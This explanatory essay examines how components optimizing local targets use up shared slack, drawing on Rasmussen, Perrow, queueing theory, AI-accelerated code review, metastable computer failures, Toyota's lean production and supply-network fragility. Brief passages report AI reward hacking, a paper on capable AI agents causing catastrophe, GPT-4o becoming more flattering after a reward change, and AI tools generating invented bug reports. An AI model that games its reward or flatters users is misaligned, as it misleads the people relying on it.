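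The case supports the argument only in part. The ship's operators accepted overweight trucks and excess passengers that they should have refused, whereas every supplier in the tolerance example obeyed the drawing. Rasmussen also drew his diagram after the accident, when the relevant decisions are easy to pick out from thousands of others. He believes that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another cause would very likely have set off the accident later, but nobody can test that on one ship. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. Since the simulation is built on his theory, it is better evidence that the theory is coherent than that real organisations behave this way.

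### Objections

Much real optimization is weak and stops well before any limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to cause a blackout.

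There may be a single best point to stop optimizing. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under quite general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization of the proxy increases. In the recommendation service, that turning point came when all four attributes reached 5. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that deliberately limit optimization, such as the quantilizer, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

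This is a good argument against the view that every incomplete objective ends in disaster, but it is less reassuring about slack. Someone has to notice the turning point to stop there, and it was easy to miss in the 160 ms service, where a single upgrade was enough to give most users better answers while leaving a few slow checks unfinished. When several teams share a margin, they can also use up all of it between them even if each one stops early.

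Giving the missing quantity some weight in the target can preserve it, even if the weight isn't very accurate. If the recommendation service's proxy counts diversity and well-being at half their true weight, utility ends at 19 out of a possible 20, compared with 15.5 at a tenth of the weight and 14.1 at zero. Weighting is less reliable when safety depends on a threshold. A penalty for every millisecond above 70 will not protect slow checks if the writing team considers better answers worth the penalty. A new reward can also weaken the effect of an old one, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it changed the rewards for its GPT-4o model and made the model more flattering.

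The more basic difficulty is that nobody can put a price on something they don't know about. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that when something can't be measured, it is possible to subsidize something visible that helps. For example, a government might subsidize fire extinguishers because people with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires. A firm could similarly pay each team to keep some spare capacity without knowing who needs it, but it would also pay for a lot of slack that protects nobody.

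Some improvements to a component create slack for the others. If the four suppliers had bought their new machines and kept aiming for the middle, the failure rate would have fallen from 0.27% to about two in a billion. A writing model that gave the same answers in 20 ms would have left more time for checks.

The effect of a gain depends on who uses it. Rasmussen expects that when designers widen a safety margin, people will very likely adapt and use it up, citing radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. If the new design also leaves less room to recover from a mistake, it can make the system more dangerous. He therefore prefers to show people where the boundary is, and thinks that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that pressure will erode. The suppliers likewise used up their gain in precision by aiming long, and nothing in the drawing discouraged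 this.

### Goodhart's law and externalities

Goodhart's law is the idea that pursuing a proxy can produce bad results. Typically, the measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure. A teacher who drills students on likely test questions can raise their scores without improving their education, and a better test might reveal this. In the 160 ms service, the writing team's measure stayed accurate. The answers really were better, and a better test of writing quality would not have revealed which ones were unchecked. Writing quality could still be called a bad proxy for the value of the whole service, and in that broad sense every loss of safety slack is a case of Goodhart's law. But the team needs a different remedy, which is to find out who depends on its spare time rather than measure its own work more carefully.

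An externality is a harm that a decision does to people who had no part in it, such as the smoke from a factory that dirties a neighbour's washing. Teams that use up each other's slack do this kind of harm. The neighbour can see the smoke and complain, and a government that knows about it can tax it, but the checking team could not object to losing those 30 ms because it did not know it needed them. The harm may also fall on the firm that owns both teams, which, unlike the factory's owner, has a strong reason to prevent it once somebody explains what the spare time was for.

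## Tight coupling and hidden capacity

The new model in the 160 ms service left writing and checking tightly coupled. The sociologist Charles Perrow described the signs of this condition in *Normal Accidents* (1984):

- The work cannot wait.
- The steps have to happen in one particular order.
- Only one method will do the job.
- Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack.
- Buffers, backups and substitutes exist only where designers have provided them.

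In a loosely coupled system, people can postpone a step, change the order or make do with whatever is at hand. Perrow notes that such systems also have buffers by luck, like the bakery's twenty minutes. Accidental buffers are probably the easiest to lose, because no designer can explain what they are for.

Perrow's theory combines coupling with complexity, by which he means that parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. He argues that a complex, tightly coupled system will sooner or later have a serious accident, because a small fault will spread in a surprising way before anyone understands it. He puts nuclear power plants in this group. A university is also complex, but its parts are loosely coupled, so a lecture can be postponed if the lecturer falls ill.

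Coupling can change quickly, as it did in the 160 ms service, but Perrow classifies whole industries as if it were a fixed property of each.

### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and a radar plane was there to track the aircraft in the area. Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

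The operation had written procedures that should have prevented the accident, but over three years the units had moved away from them. The rules barred allied aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had searched it, but the helicopters often went in first. Inside the zone, their crews stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it and used the wrong identification code. Each habit suited the people who had it, and for years nothing went wrong.

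Snook calls this *practical drift*, and it has four stages:

1. Planners write rules for the situation in which units depend on each other most.
2. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so the rules seem to cost effort for nothing.
3. Each unit adapts its practice to its own work, and the adapted practice becomes normal.
4. One day the units meet in a situation that needs the original rules. Each acts as if the others still followed them.

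Unlike the people in Rasmussen's account, Snook's units could drift a long way without coming near an accident, as long as they rarely met. The danger came from the combination of their habits, which no single unit could see. The fighter pilots also contributed to the accident by mistaking the helicopters for a Soviet-built type when they flew past to look at them.

### Organisations that seem to defy the theory

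Perrow's theory is hard to test. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to conclude that the system had a high degree of both. A long safe period doesn't refute the theory either, since Perrow expects these accidents to be rare.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for counterexamples by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which seemed complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they did. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to practices such as constant training and overlapping checks. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop operations.

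One reply is that these organisations are less tightly coupled than they look, since air traffic controllers and peacetime carrier crews have the slack that Dulac and colleagues describe. On this view, their safety record is evidence that slack is valuable. But the reply is too convenient if people use it only after they know which organisations were safe. A fair test would measure coupling before looking at safety records, which is difficult on a flight deck but much easier for a queue or a computer service, where slack can be measured directly.

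### Why the last spare capacity matters most

Suppose an engineer reviews changes to a program before they go live, and can handle an average of ten a day. If an average of *a* changes arrive each day, and *a* is less than ten, a change takes an average of 1/(10 − *a*) days from its arrival to the end of its review.

| Arrivals per day | Reviewer's spare time | Mean time in the system | Mean number of changes in the system |
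|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 5% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 1% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 | none | no steady state | no steady state |

Raising arrivals from five to eight a day gives the firm three more reviews a day and delays each change by about a third of a day. Raising them from 9 to 9.5 adds only half a review a day and delays each change by a further full day. At ten arrivals a day there is no steady state, so the backlog tends to grow as long as work keeps coming.

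The delay comes from variation in arrivals and review times. If one change arrived every tenth of a day and each review took exactly that long, the reviewer could work without a break and nothing would wait. But real changes bunch together, and the reviewer can catch up only in time that would otherwise have been idle. A backlog of five extra changes takes about two and a half days to clear at eight arrivals a day, but about ten days at 9.5, and another bunch has probably arrived by then.

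The formula assumes that one reviewer takes the changes in order of arrival, that changes arrive at random at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the queue, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. This last assumption matters less than some of the others. If every review took the same time, the mean at 9.5 arrivals would be about one day instead of two, but it would still rise without limit as arrivals approached ten.

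The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer never hurries. A reviewer with 19 changes waiting can approve a few after a glance. This shortens the queue, so a manager who watches only the queue will think the problem has gone away.

### Code and bug reports that arrive faster than people can check them

Something similar has happened at software firms since AI tools began to write much of their code. Programmers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a bundle of changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes the old balance between writing and reviewing to a "happy accident of relative speed". Reviewers could keep up because reading a colleague's code took less time than writing it. Nobody had planned for review to depend on slow writing, and AI tools have now made writing fast.

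In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. More pull requests received automated review than human review, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

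This resembles the hurried reviewer in the queue example, but He and colleagues also found that the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the old reviews had contained slack that protected nobody, or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. The harm may also take longer to appear, or take a form that these two rates don't measure, such as a design that only one person understands. The study is good evidence that a local objective used up the reviewers' spare capacity, but not that the software became less safe.

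In other cases the result was delay. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents, which can complete long tasks with little help, raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Successive kinds of AI tools together raised the number of saved changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

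Delays caused by careful review are safer than skimmed reviews, because managers can see the missing output and hire more reviewers. When reviewers skim, the output arrives on time and the drop in scrutiny may not show up in any figure that managers follow.

Large firms also struggle to keep up with code review. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over a year at Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

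AI can also review code, but so far that has not removed the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. The survey can't settle whether AI review helps, because the people with the longest queues may be the first to try it.

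Reports of security flaws used to be limited as well, because finding a flaw took skill and time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, and his project used to pay people for such reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how AI tools then produced a flood of invented reports, with functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. He ended the payments on 1 February 2026. The reports have since become much better, which has made his work harder because he can't dismiss a plausible report quickly. Each one takes hours or days to assess, and several people may run the same tool and send him the same flaw.

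Google has also paused its bug bounties for open source because its staff could not keep up with the automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). An alternative is for senders to check their reports first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves the projects time, but it works only if senders are willing to do the checking.

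### Hospitals without an empty bed

In a chain of queues, a full component can stop the ones before it. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, wrote about this with Rasmussen in *"Going solid"* (2005). The title is a term steam-plant engineers use for a boiler filling completely with water. A boiler normally has a cushion of steam above the water. Steam compresses easily, so adding a little water raises the pressure only a little. Once water fills the boiler, the same addition raises the pressure sharply, because water hardly compresses.

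Empty beds let a hospital absorb delays. While some are free, a late discharge on one ward doesn't affect surgery. When every bed is full, a patient can't leave the operating theatre until intensive care has room, intensive care can't move anyone out until a ward has room, and the ward may not have room until one patient gets the prescription he needs to go home. The next operation then depends on the pharmacy, though neither the surgeon nor the pharmacist is likely to know this.

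Cook and Rasmussen say that hospitals used to be loosely coupled but became more tightly coupled as better management and information systems let managers find and fill unused capacity. Factories made a similar trade when they cut their stock. Cook and Rasmussen draw on clinical experience and Rasmussen's model of drift to make a good case for how hospitals become fragile, but they don't measure how many patients are harmed as a result.

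### Systems that stay down

Some computer systems stay overloaded after the cause of the overload has gone, a pattern that Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A full hospital, by contrast, recovers once enough patients go home, and the code reviewer catches up after a quiet week. The paper's examples come from years of running services that span many computers.

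Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a simple case. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operators put a cache in front of it, which is a fast store that keeps copies of recent answers. If the cache can answer 90% of requests, only one in ten reaches the database, so the service can now handle 3,000 a second. Then the cache restarts and loses its contents:

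1. All 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle.
2. Most of them time out, meaning that the program that sent the request gives up waiting.
3. Many of those programs try again, which adds to the load.
4. The cache refills only when the database answers in time. Hardly any answers arrive in time, so the cache stays nearly empty.

The cache server may be back within a minute, but the overload continues. To end it, the operators have to turn most users away until the database can cope, then let them return as the cache fills.

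Improving the cache increases the overload when it fails. If engineers raise the share of requests the cache can answer from 90% to 95%, the same database can support 6,000 requests a second. But a restart that empties the cache would then send the database twenty times the load it can handle, up from ten times before the improvement.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states, which depend on load:

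- In the *stable* state, load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload.
- In the *vulnerable* state, the system handles its normal load without trouble, but a temporary overload can tip it into failure.
- In the *metastable failure* state, the system is permanently overloaded and completes very little useful work.

The boundary between the first two states is the system's *hidden capacity*. For the database and its cache, this is at most 300 requests a second, a tenth of the service's normal traffic. Normal operation doesn't reveal this limit, because the service works equally well above and below it.

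Huang and colleagues calculate a safe load by dividing a system's normal capacity by the largest factor by which an overload can multiply its work. If programs retry a failed request at most twice, each request can turn into three, so the system is certain to recover as long as its normal load is below a third of its capacity. If they retry without limit, no load is safe. If an overload also slows the machines, the safe load is lower still.

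*It is OK to be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) gives the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and carries 750, but has a hidden capacity of 500, the load above which recovery is no longer certain. The system is 250 requests a second over that level, though an engineer who looks only at its load and its 1,000-request limit would see a quarter of the capacity free.

With a quarter of its capacity free, the system can absorb a jump of fewer than 250 requests a second without overloading. After a larger jump, it will recover as long as somebody removes the cause before retries have multiplied the load by 1,000/750, or about 1.33. If the normal load were 950, a jump of 50 would be enough to start an overload, and the engineers would have to act before the load grew by about 5%. As with the code reviewer, the last part of the spare capacity provides the most time.

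### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, in the preceding decade were metastable. The 22 failures most often caused outages of four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, triggered about 45%, but correcting the mistake didn't end the failure.

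The survey can't show how often such failures happen, because firms publish reports mainly about their worst outages and many reports leave out important details. For some of the cases, the paper says only that a metastable failure is plausible. In one incident, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity had enough slack to recover from a severe overload without help once the cause was gone.

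The best-documented case did not depend on retries. On a busy day, engineers at Twitter tested a core service under peak load. The queue of requests grew and filled the computers' memory, so the machines spent more time clearing out unused data. That left less time to process requests, so the queue grew further. The success rate kept dropping until the engineers had reduced the load three times, and the service did not fully recover until they restarted it.

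These failures fit the argument about local objectives better than the Cloudflare outage did. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that Bronson and colleagues often traced the root cause to a feature that makes a system more efficient or more reliable, and he gives retries as an example. A team that watches its daily error rate will see it fall when it adds retries, since a request that fails once usually succeeds the second time, but the extra retries can also turn a short outage into a long one. Brooker also thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstated how new their idea was, and mentions that Rasmussen had seen the organisational side of it long before.

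### Components that destabilize each other

Overload may be only a symptom of an underlying fault. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that fault as a cycle of components in which each one responds to trouble by trying to restore order in its own work, which disturbs the next.

The main example has two components, a server and a retrier. The server can answer up to 35 requests per time step, and users send 30. The retrier forwards these requests to the server and resends any that go unanswered for four steps. Each component would stabilize on its own if the other functioned properly. The server works through its queue whenever fewer than 35 requests arrive per step, and the retrier stops resending once it receives answers.

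Now users send a burst of extra requests, and the queue grows until answers take longer than four steps. The retrier resends the overdue requests. The server can handle only five extra requests per step, and twenty overdue requests, each resent every four steps, use up that capacity. The server can't detect copies of requests it has already answered, so it answers them again while new requests wait behind them and become overdue too. The system recovers from a short burst, but after a long enough one it never does, even though users are back to 30 requests per step.

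Neither component is faulty when an engineer tests it alone, and each does what its designers wanted. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a metastable failure can't happen without a cycle of this kind. A cycle doesn't always lead to failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components do their work.

The pair can become safe without extra capacity. The server could keep new requests in a separate queue and answer them before the copies, or the retrier could wait longer after each failed attempt. Waiting time is also a kind of slack, and teams have reason to reduce it, since a program that gives up quickly recovers faster from a small glitch. Huang and colleagues found that a short time limit helped to start and sustain an AWS outage in 2014.

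The causal account also covers cases that don't look like overload, such as a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users where the number of active servers kept going up and down. But so far Farahbakhsh and colleagues have applied their method only to simplified models, and they call it a modest first step towards software in real use.

### Choosing to run in the vulnerable state

Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote both the original paper and the survey, argues that staying in the stable state, with load below hidden capacity, is sometimes impossible and otherwise often too expensive. In his example, hidden capacity is always half of total capacity, so a load of 750 would require a system that can handle 1,500, and the operators' system handles only 1,000. To stay below hidden capacity, the database behind the cache would have to be ten times as large, which would leave little reason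 to have the cache.

He recommends managing the risk instead. Operators should learn how their system's environment actually behaves, because Charapko found that delays between cloud computers sometimes jumped to 3,000 times their usual length. They should design the system to withstand common shocks, which includes not tuning it so closely to the usual case that unusual requests take a great deal of work to process. They should also protect the parts that are hardest to expand, such as databases, by refusing some requests before those parts are overwhelmed.

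This argument is persuasive for operators who know roughly where their hidden capacity is. They can use tools such as the models in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) to predict when a service is vulnerable. The argument is weaker for a system that became vulnerable through a series of separate improvements, because nobody has decided to accept the risk or prepared to refuse requests.

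Refusing work also means deciding which work to refuse. To keep running under pressure, a service can turn some users away, or it can answer everyone but skip the checks that keep them safe, as the 160 ms service did and Azure's rule allowed.

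## Lean production and the removal of stock

In 1987 Haruo Shimada and John Paul MacDuffie, researchers in a car-industry programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, placed the Japanese car factories in the United States on a scale from "fragile" to "robust". A fragile factory kept little or no stock between its steps, and a robust one kept plenty. Their colleague John Krafcik, a former engineer at a California plant run jointly by Toyota and General Motors, first considered calling Toyota's approach fragile too. He settled on "lean", which Cusumano, Holweg and colleagues (2021), in *Commentaries on "The Lenses of Lean"*, describe as the more positive word.

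Both words fit. A factory with little stock stops soon after a delivery fails, and it costs less to run on every other day.

### How stock hides defects

Lean production saves on storage, but the stronger argument for it is that stock hides defects. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts an hour and a worker at the next station fits them in the order they were made, with 800 parts waiting between them. If the machine starts drilling holes in the wrong place, the worker won't find out for eight hours, and by then all 800 waiting parts are bad. With only 20 parts waiting, the worker finds out after 12 minutes, when whoever runs the machine probably still remembers what changed.

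The size of the buffer also determines how long it protects the next station. If the machine breaks down, 800 parts keep that station going for eight hours and 20 parts keep it going for 12 minutes. A buffer hides a fault for exactly as long as it covers a stoppage, so a manager can't expose faults sooner without also shortening the protection against stoppages.

Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, joined the company in 1943. He found piles of components and half-finished vehicles, and defects that nobody caught until final assembly, weeks or months later. He had an engine shop make only one day's worth of parts at a time, and arranged for each step to make more only once the next step had used up its supply. He said he got the idea from reading about American supermarkets, which replaced goods only as customers bought them. Workers checked their own work before handing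 it on, and could stop the assembly line for serious problems.

Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013) describes the opposite approach at a GM engine plant in 1995. Managers there kept the machines running no matter what and stored the surplus parts in many places. These parts were often defective, which caused trouble later in production. The plant was half as productive as the Toyota plant it compared itself with.

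Toyota also did better company-wide. After adjusting for differences such as how many parts each company made itself, Cusumano and colleagues report that Toyota built 50% more vehicles per worker than the average of GM, Ford and Chrysler in 1965, and 2.2 times as many in 1983. Toyota turned over its stock 11 times a year in the late 1950s and 36 times in 1983, so its stock fell from about a month's worth to ten days' worth. GM still held about a month's worth in 1983.

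It is hard to say how much of Toyota's advantage came from low stock, because Toyota changed many other things in the same years. Nissan gradually imitated Toyota and had narrowed the productivity gap by about 1970. In the early 1970s, however, Nissan still turned over its stock only 14 times a year, compared with Toyota's 23.

### What has to be in place first

Low stock exposes a fault, but somebody still has to fix it before the next station runs out of parts. Krafcik called a factory with large buffers "a safe bet for a steady, if unexceptional return". He thought a lean one was riskier but could do better if it had well-trained workers, responsive suppliers and products designed to be easy to make well. In his survey of car plants, a few signs of good management, such as teamwork and low absenteeism, predicted productivity far better than the level of automation did. Toyota's union also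 cooperated, whereas unions at Nissan and in the United States and Europe at first restricted many of the same practices.

A firm that copies the low stock without these supports takes on the risk but learns little. If nobody at the drilling machine has the time or authority to fix the cause of a breakdown, a buffer of 20 parts just means that every breakdown longer than 12 minutes stops the next station. According to *Learning to evolve*, many Western manufacturers copied Toyota's shop-floor techniques but struggled to adopt its culture, so their early efforts often brought only local improvements.

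Toyota also limited how lean its factories became. *Lean Production and the Toyota Production System* describes them as a compromise between cutting waste, keeping output level, and not overstraining people or machines.

Cutting stock can also use up slack outside the factory. Under *just-in-time* production, parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them, usually in small, frequent deliveries. Cusumano and colleagues recall that Japan suffered massive traffic jams and supply breakdowns when too many companies worked this way with too little reserve stock. By replacing stored parts with frequent deliveries, each company used more of the road capacity that the others' deliveries also needed.

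### The Aisin fire

On 1 February 1997 a fire at a plant of Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers, destroyed the lines that made a small brake valve. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes the valve as about the size of a pack of cigarettes and costing at most 1,400 yen. Nearly every Toyota needed one, only Aisin made it, and Toyota had two or three days' worth in stock. Replacing the special machines could take months.

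- On 3 February Toyota announced the shutdown of 20 of the group's 30 assembly lines.
- On 4 and 5 February practically all the group's plants were closed.
- On 6 February the first two plants reopened.
- By 10 February every assembly plant was working again, and the group was making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day.
- A week later it was back to the planned 15,500.

The plants reopened because about 70 firms had started making the valve, most of them for the first time. One was a sewing-machine manufacturer that had never made a car part. A small supplier with 320 employees delivered the first prototype two days after the fire. The firms all started work before agreeing on payment. Aisin later covered their costs, and Toyota gave its direct suppliers a bonus of more than 15 billion yen in total.

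Nishiguchi and Beaudet credit just-in-time production with much of this recovery. They argue that because low stock turns routine problems into small crises, Toyota's suppliers had spent years learning to solve problems quickly and together. None of the firms they interviewed was thinking of giving up just-in-time production.

This is a good argument, but the recovery also depended on a different kind of slack. Aisin's own lines were fast because they could do only one job. The other firms used general-purpose machines, which were slower but could switch to a new part within days. Denso, another large supplier, freed about 40 of these machines by sending some of its usual work elsewhere. Toyota was relying on such machines even though no contract required anyone to keep them. A supplier that had replaced them with faster single-purpose lines would have met its own targets better but been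 less able to help.

The evidence for the training effect is also limited. Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed managers at six firms, all of which took part in the rescue, so the study had no well-stocked firms for comparison. The fire did not affect production at Isuzu, which bought the same valve but had five days' worth in stock and could switch to models that used a different one.

Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles and says it made up most of them through overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet still put the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen. Aisin made 32,500 valves a day, so buying ten more days' worth would have cost at most 455 million yen (32,500 × 1,400 yen × 10). That looks cheap in hindsight, but a car has more than 30,000 parts, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet consider a safety stock of every one too costly. Their reasoning is weaker for parts that come from a single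 factory, because there should be far fewer of them and a firm can list them in advance.

They are right to expect any particular accident to be rare, but supply disruptions are common overall. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) cites an industry study that counted 1,069 worldwide in six months of 2018. Not every firm recovers as Toyota did. After a fire at a Philips chip plant in March 2000, the phone maker Ericsson could not get critical parts. It lost sales estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars and later left the mobile phone business.

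### Chips for cars

A nearby firm with a general-purpose machine can make a brake valve but not a chip. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan disrupted Toyota partly through firms several steps up its supply chain. According to Elliott and colleagues, Toyota then began to map its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. The map reached the tenth level and listed 400,000 items but was still incomplete.

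Toyota made an exception to just-in-time for chips, which take months to produce, and had its suppliers hold several months' worth. When chips ran short worldwide in early 2021, this stock helped Toyota keep building cars while rivals closed plants. The shortage outlasted the stock, and Toyota had to cut production later that year.

A further disruption began in autumn 2025 at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government intervened in the company's management, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. About 70% of its shipments came from a single assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

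Those exports were about to resume by early November, Chaiyaporn (2025) reported in *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce*. But the Chinese sites could no longer count on foreign wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Nexperia's Chinese arm did not announce a domestic supply until August 2026, after 330 days of disruption according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). In *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, Li (2026) expects that the company may end up with separate Chinese and European supply chains.

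The fight over control of Nexperia continued in November 2026. Nexperia is seeking about $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). On 11 November a Dutch court imposed restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Court-appointed officials will ask investors whether they want a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

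Deliveries were improving week by week in July, according to the German news report *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026), but demand has since exceeded them. In Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), Nexperia's interim chief executive called the company "totally oversubscribed" and said the car industry was suffering "quite heavily". Some of its competitors had moved capacity away from simple chips, as manufacturers favoured more profitable products for AI data centres.

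The shift to AI chips is a better example of the pattern than the political dispute, which had little to do with local objectives. Each manufacturer that switches earns more, but carmakers lose a supplier they could have turned to when Nexperia's deliveries failed.

### Why firms that protect themselves can still form a fragile network

Carmakers and their suppliers know about these risks and spend money to reduce them, for example by finding a second supplier or working more closely with the ones they have. Elliott and colleagues ask whether a network is safe once every firm has invested as much in these measures as is profitable. In their model, each firm needs *m* essential inputs, all made to order, and has *n* possible suppliers of each. A link to a supplier works with probability *x*, called the link strength. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has at least one working link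 to a supplier that can itself produce.

Let *r* be the share of firms that can produce. Any one supplier delivers with probability *xr*, so all *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*. The firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*, and it gets all *m* inputs with that probability raised to the power *m*. In a very deep network, a firm and its suppliers are in the same position, so their chances of working must be equal:

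*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

With two inputs and two possible suppliers of each, the equation can be solved by hand.

1. The expression 1 − (1 − *xr*)² equals *xr*(2 − *xr*), so the equation becomes *r* = *x*²*r*²(2 − *xr*)².
2. One solution is always *r* = 0, because if no supplier works, no firm does. To find the others, divide by *r* and write *y* for *xr*. This gives 1 = *x* · *y*(2 − *y*)².
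3. The derivative of *y*(2 − *y*)² is (2 − *y*)(2 − 3*y*). Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at *y* = 2/3, where *y*(2 − *y*)² reaches its largest value, 32/27.
4. A working network therefore needs *x* to be at least 27/32, about 0.844. At that strength, *r* = *y*/*x* = 64/81, about 0.79.

If the strength of the links falls even slightly below 27/32, the only remaining solution is zero, so the share of working firms drops from 79% to zero. Elliott and colleagues call this threshold a precipice.

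Real supply chains have a limited number of layers. Applying the formula once for each layer, starting from suppliers that always work, gives these shares of working firms:

| Link strength | One layer | Ten layers | Very deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 95% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 88% | under 1% | 0% |

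With ten layers, about as many as Toyota's map covered, the network fails over a narrow range of link strengths rather than at a single point. Lowering link strength from 0.85 to 0.75 still stops almost the whole network, although it would barely affect a firm whose own suppliers were all working.

### Why firms stop at the edge

Suppose every link in a very deep network has a strength of 0.90, so 97% of firms can produce. One firm saves money by letting its own links weaken to 0.84. Its suppliers are as reliable as before, so its probability of being able to produce falls only to 93%. The saving may well be worth that four-point drop, but if every firm makes the same saving, none of them can produce.

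How much firms invest in strong supplier links depends on how productive the network is compared with the cost of those links. In a very productive network, each firm has enough reason of its own to invest that link strength stays well above the level at which production collapses. In a very unproductive one, strong links aren't worth their cost and production collapses. In between, firms invest enough to keep the network running but not enough to keep it safe, so link strength settles close to the level of collapse. It doesn't fall further because strong links become more valuable to each firm once suppliers begin to fail. A firm that can still produce also has fewer competitors and earns more.

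This outcome is inefficient. Near the edge, a small increase in everyone's link strength would prevent a huge loss of output, so a planner choosing for the whole network would never leave it there. But a single firm's links hardly affect total output, so the firm doesn't have this reason to strengthen them. Firms can stay at the edge even if they expect a shock with some probability. The extra effort is also hard to require by contract, because much of it is work like visiting a supplier's factory or questioning an odd order.

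Elliott and colleagues prove that the edge exists for two or more inputs. Their proof that firms settle there requires at least three inputs, although their numerical results suggest that two are enough.

### What the model leaves out

The firms in the model hold no stock to keep them going until a failed link is repaired. They also can't buy standard parts on an open market. If they could, they would always buy from a firm that was able to produce, and the one-layer column of the table, which has no edge, would apply. The result therefore matters most for parts made to order.

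The model also contains no large firms. Toyota buys from so much of its network that it gains from strengthening all of it, and it sends suppliers free advisers to help them improve. Nexperia is large enough to disrupt many carmakers on its own, whereas no single firm's failure in the model matters to the total.

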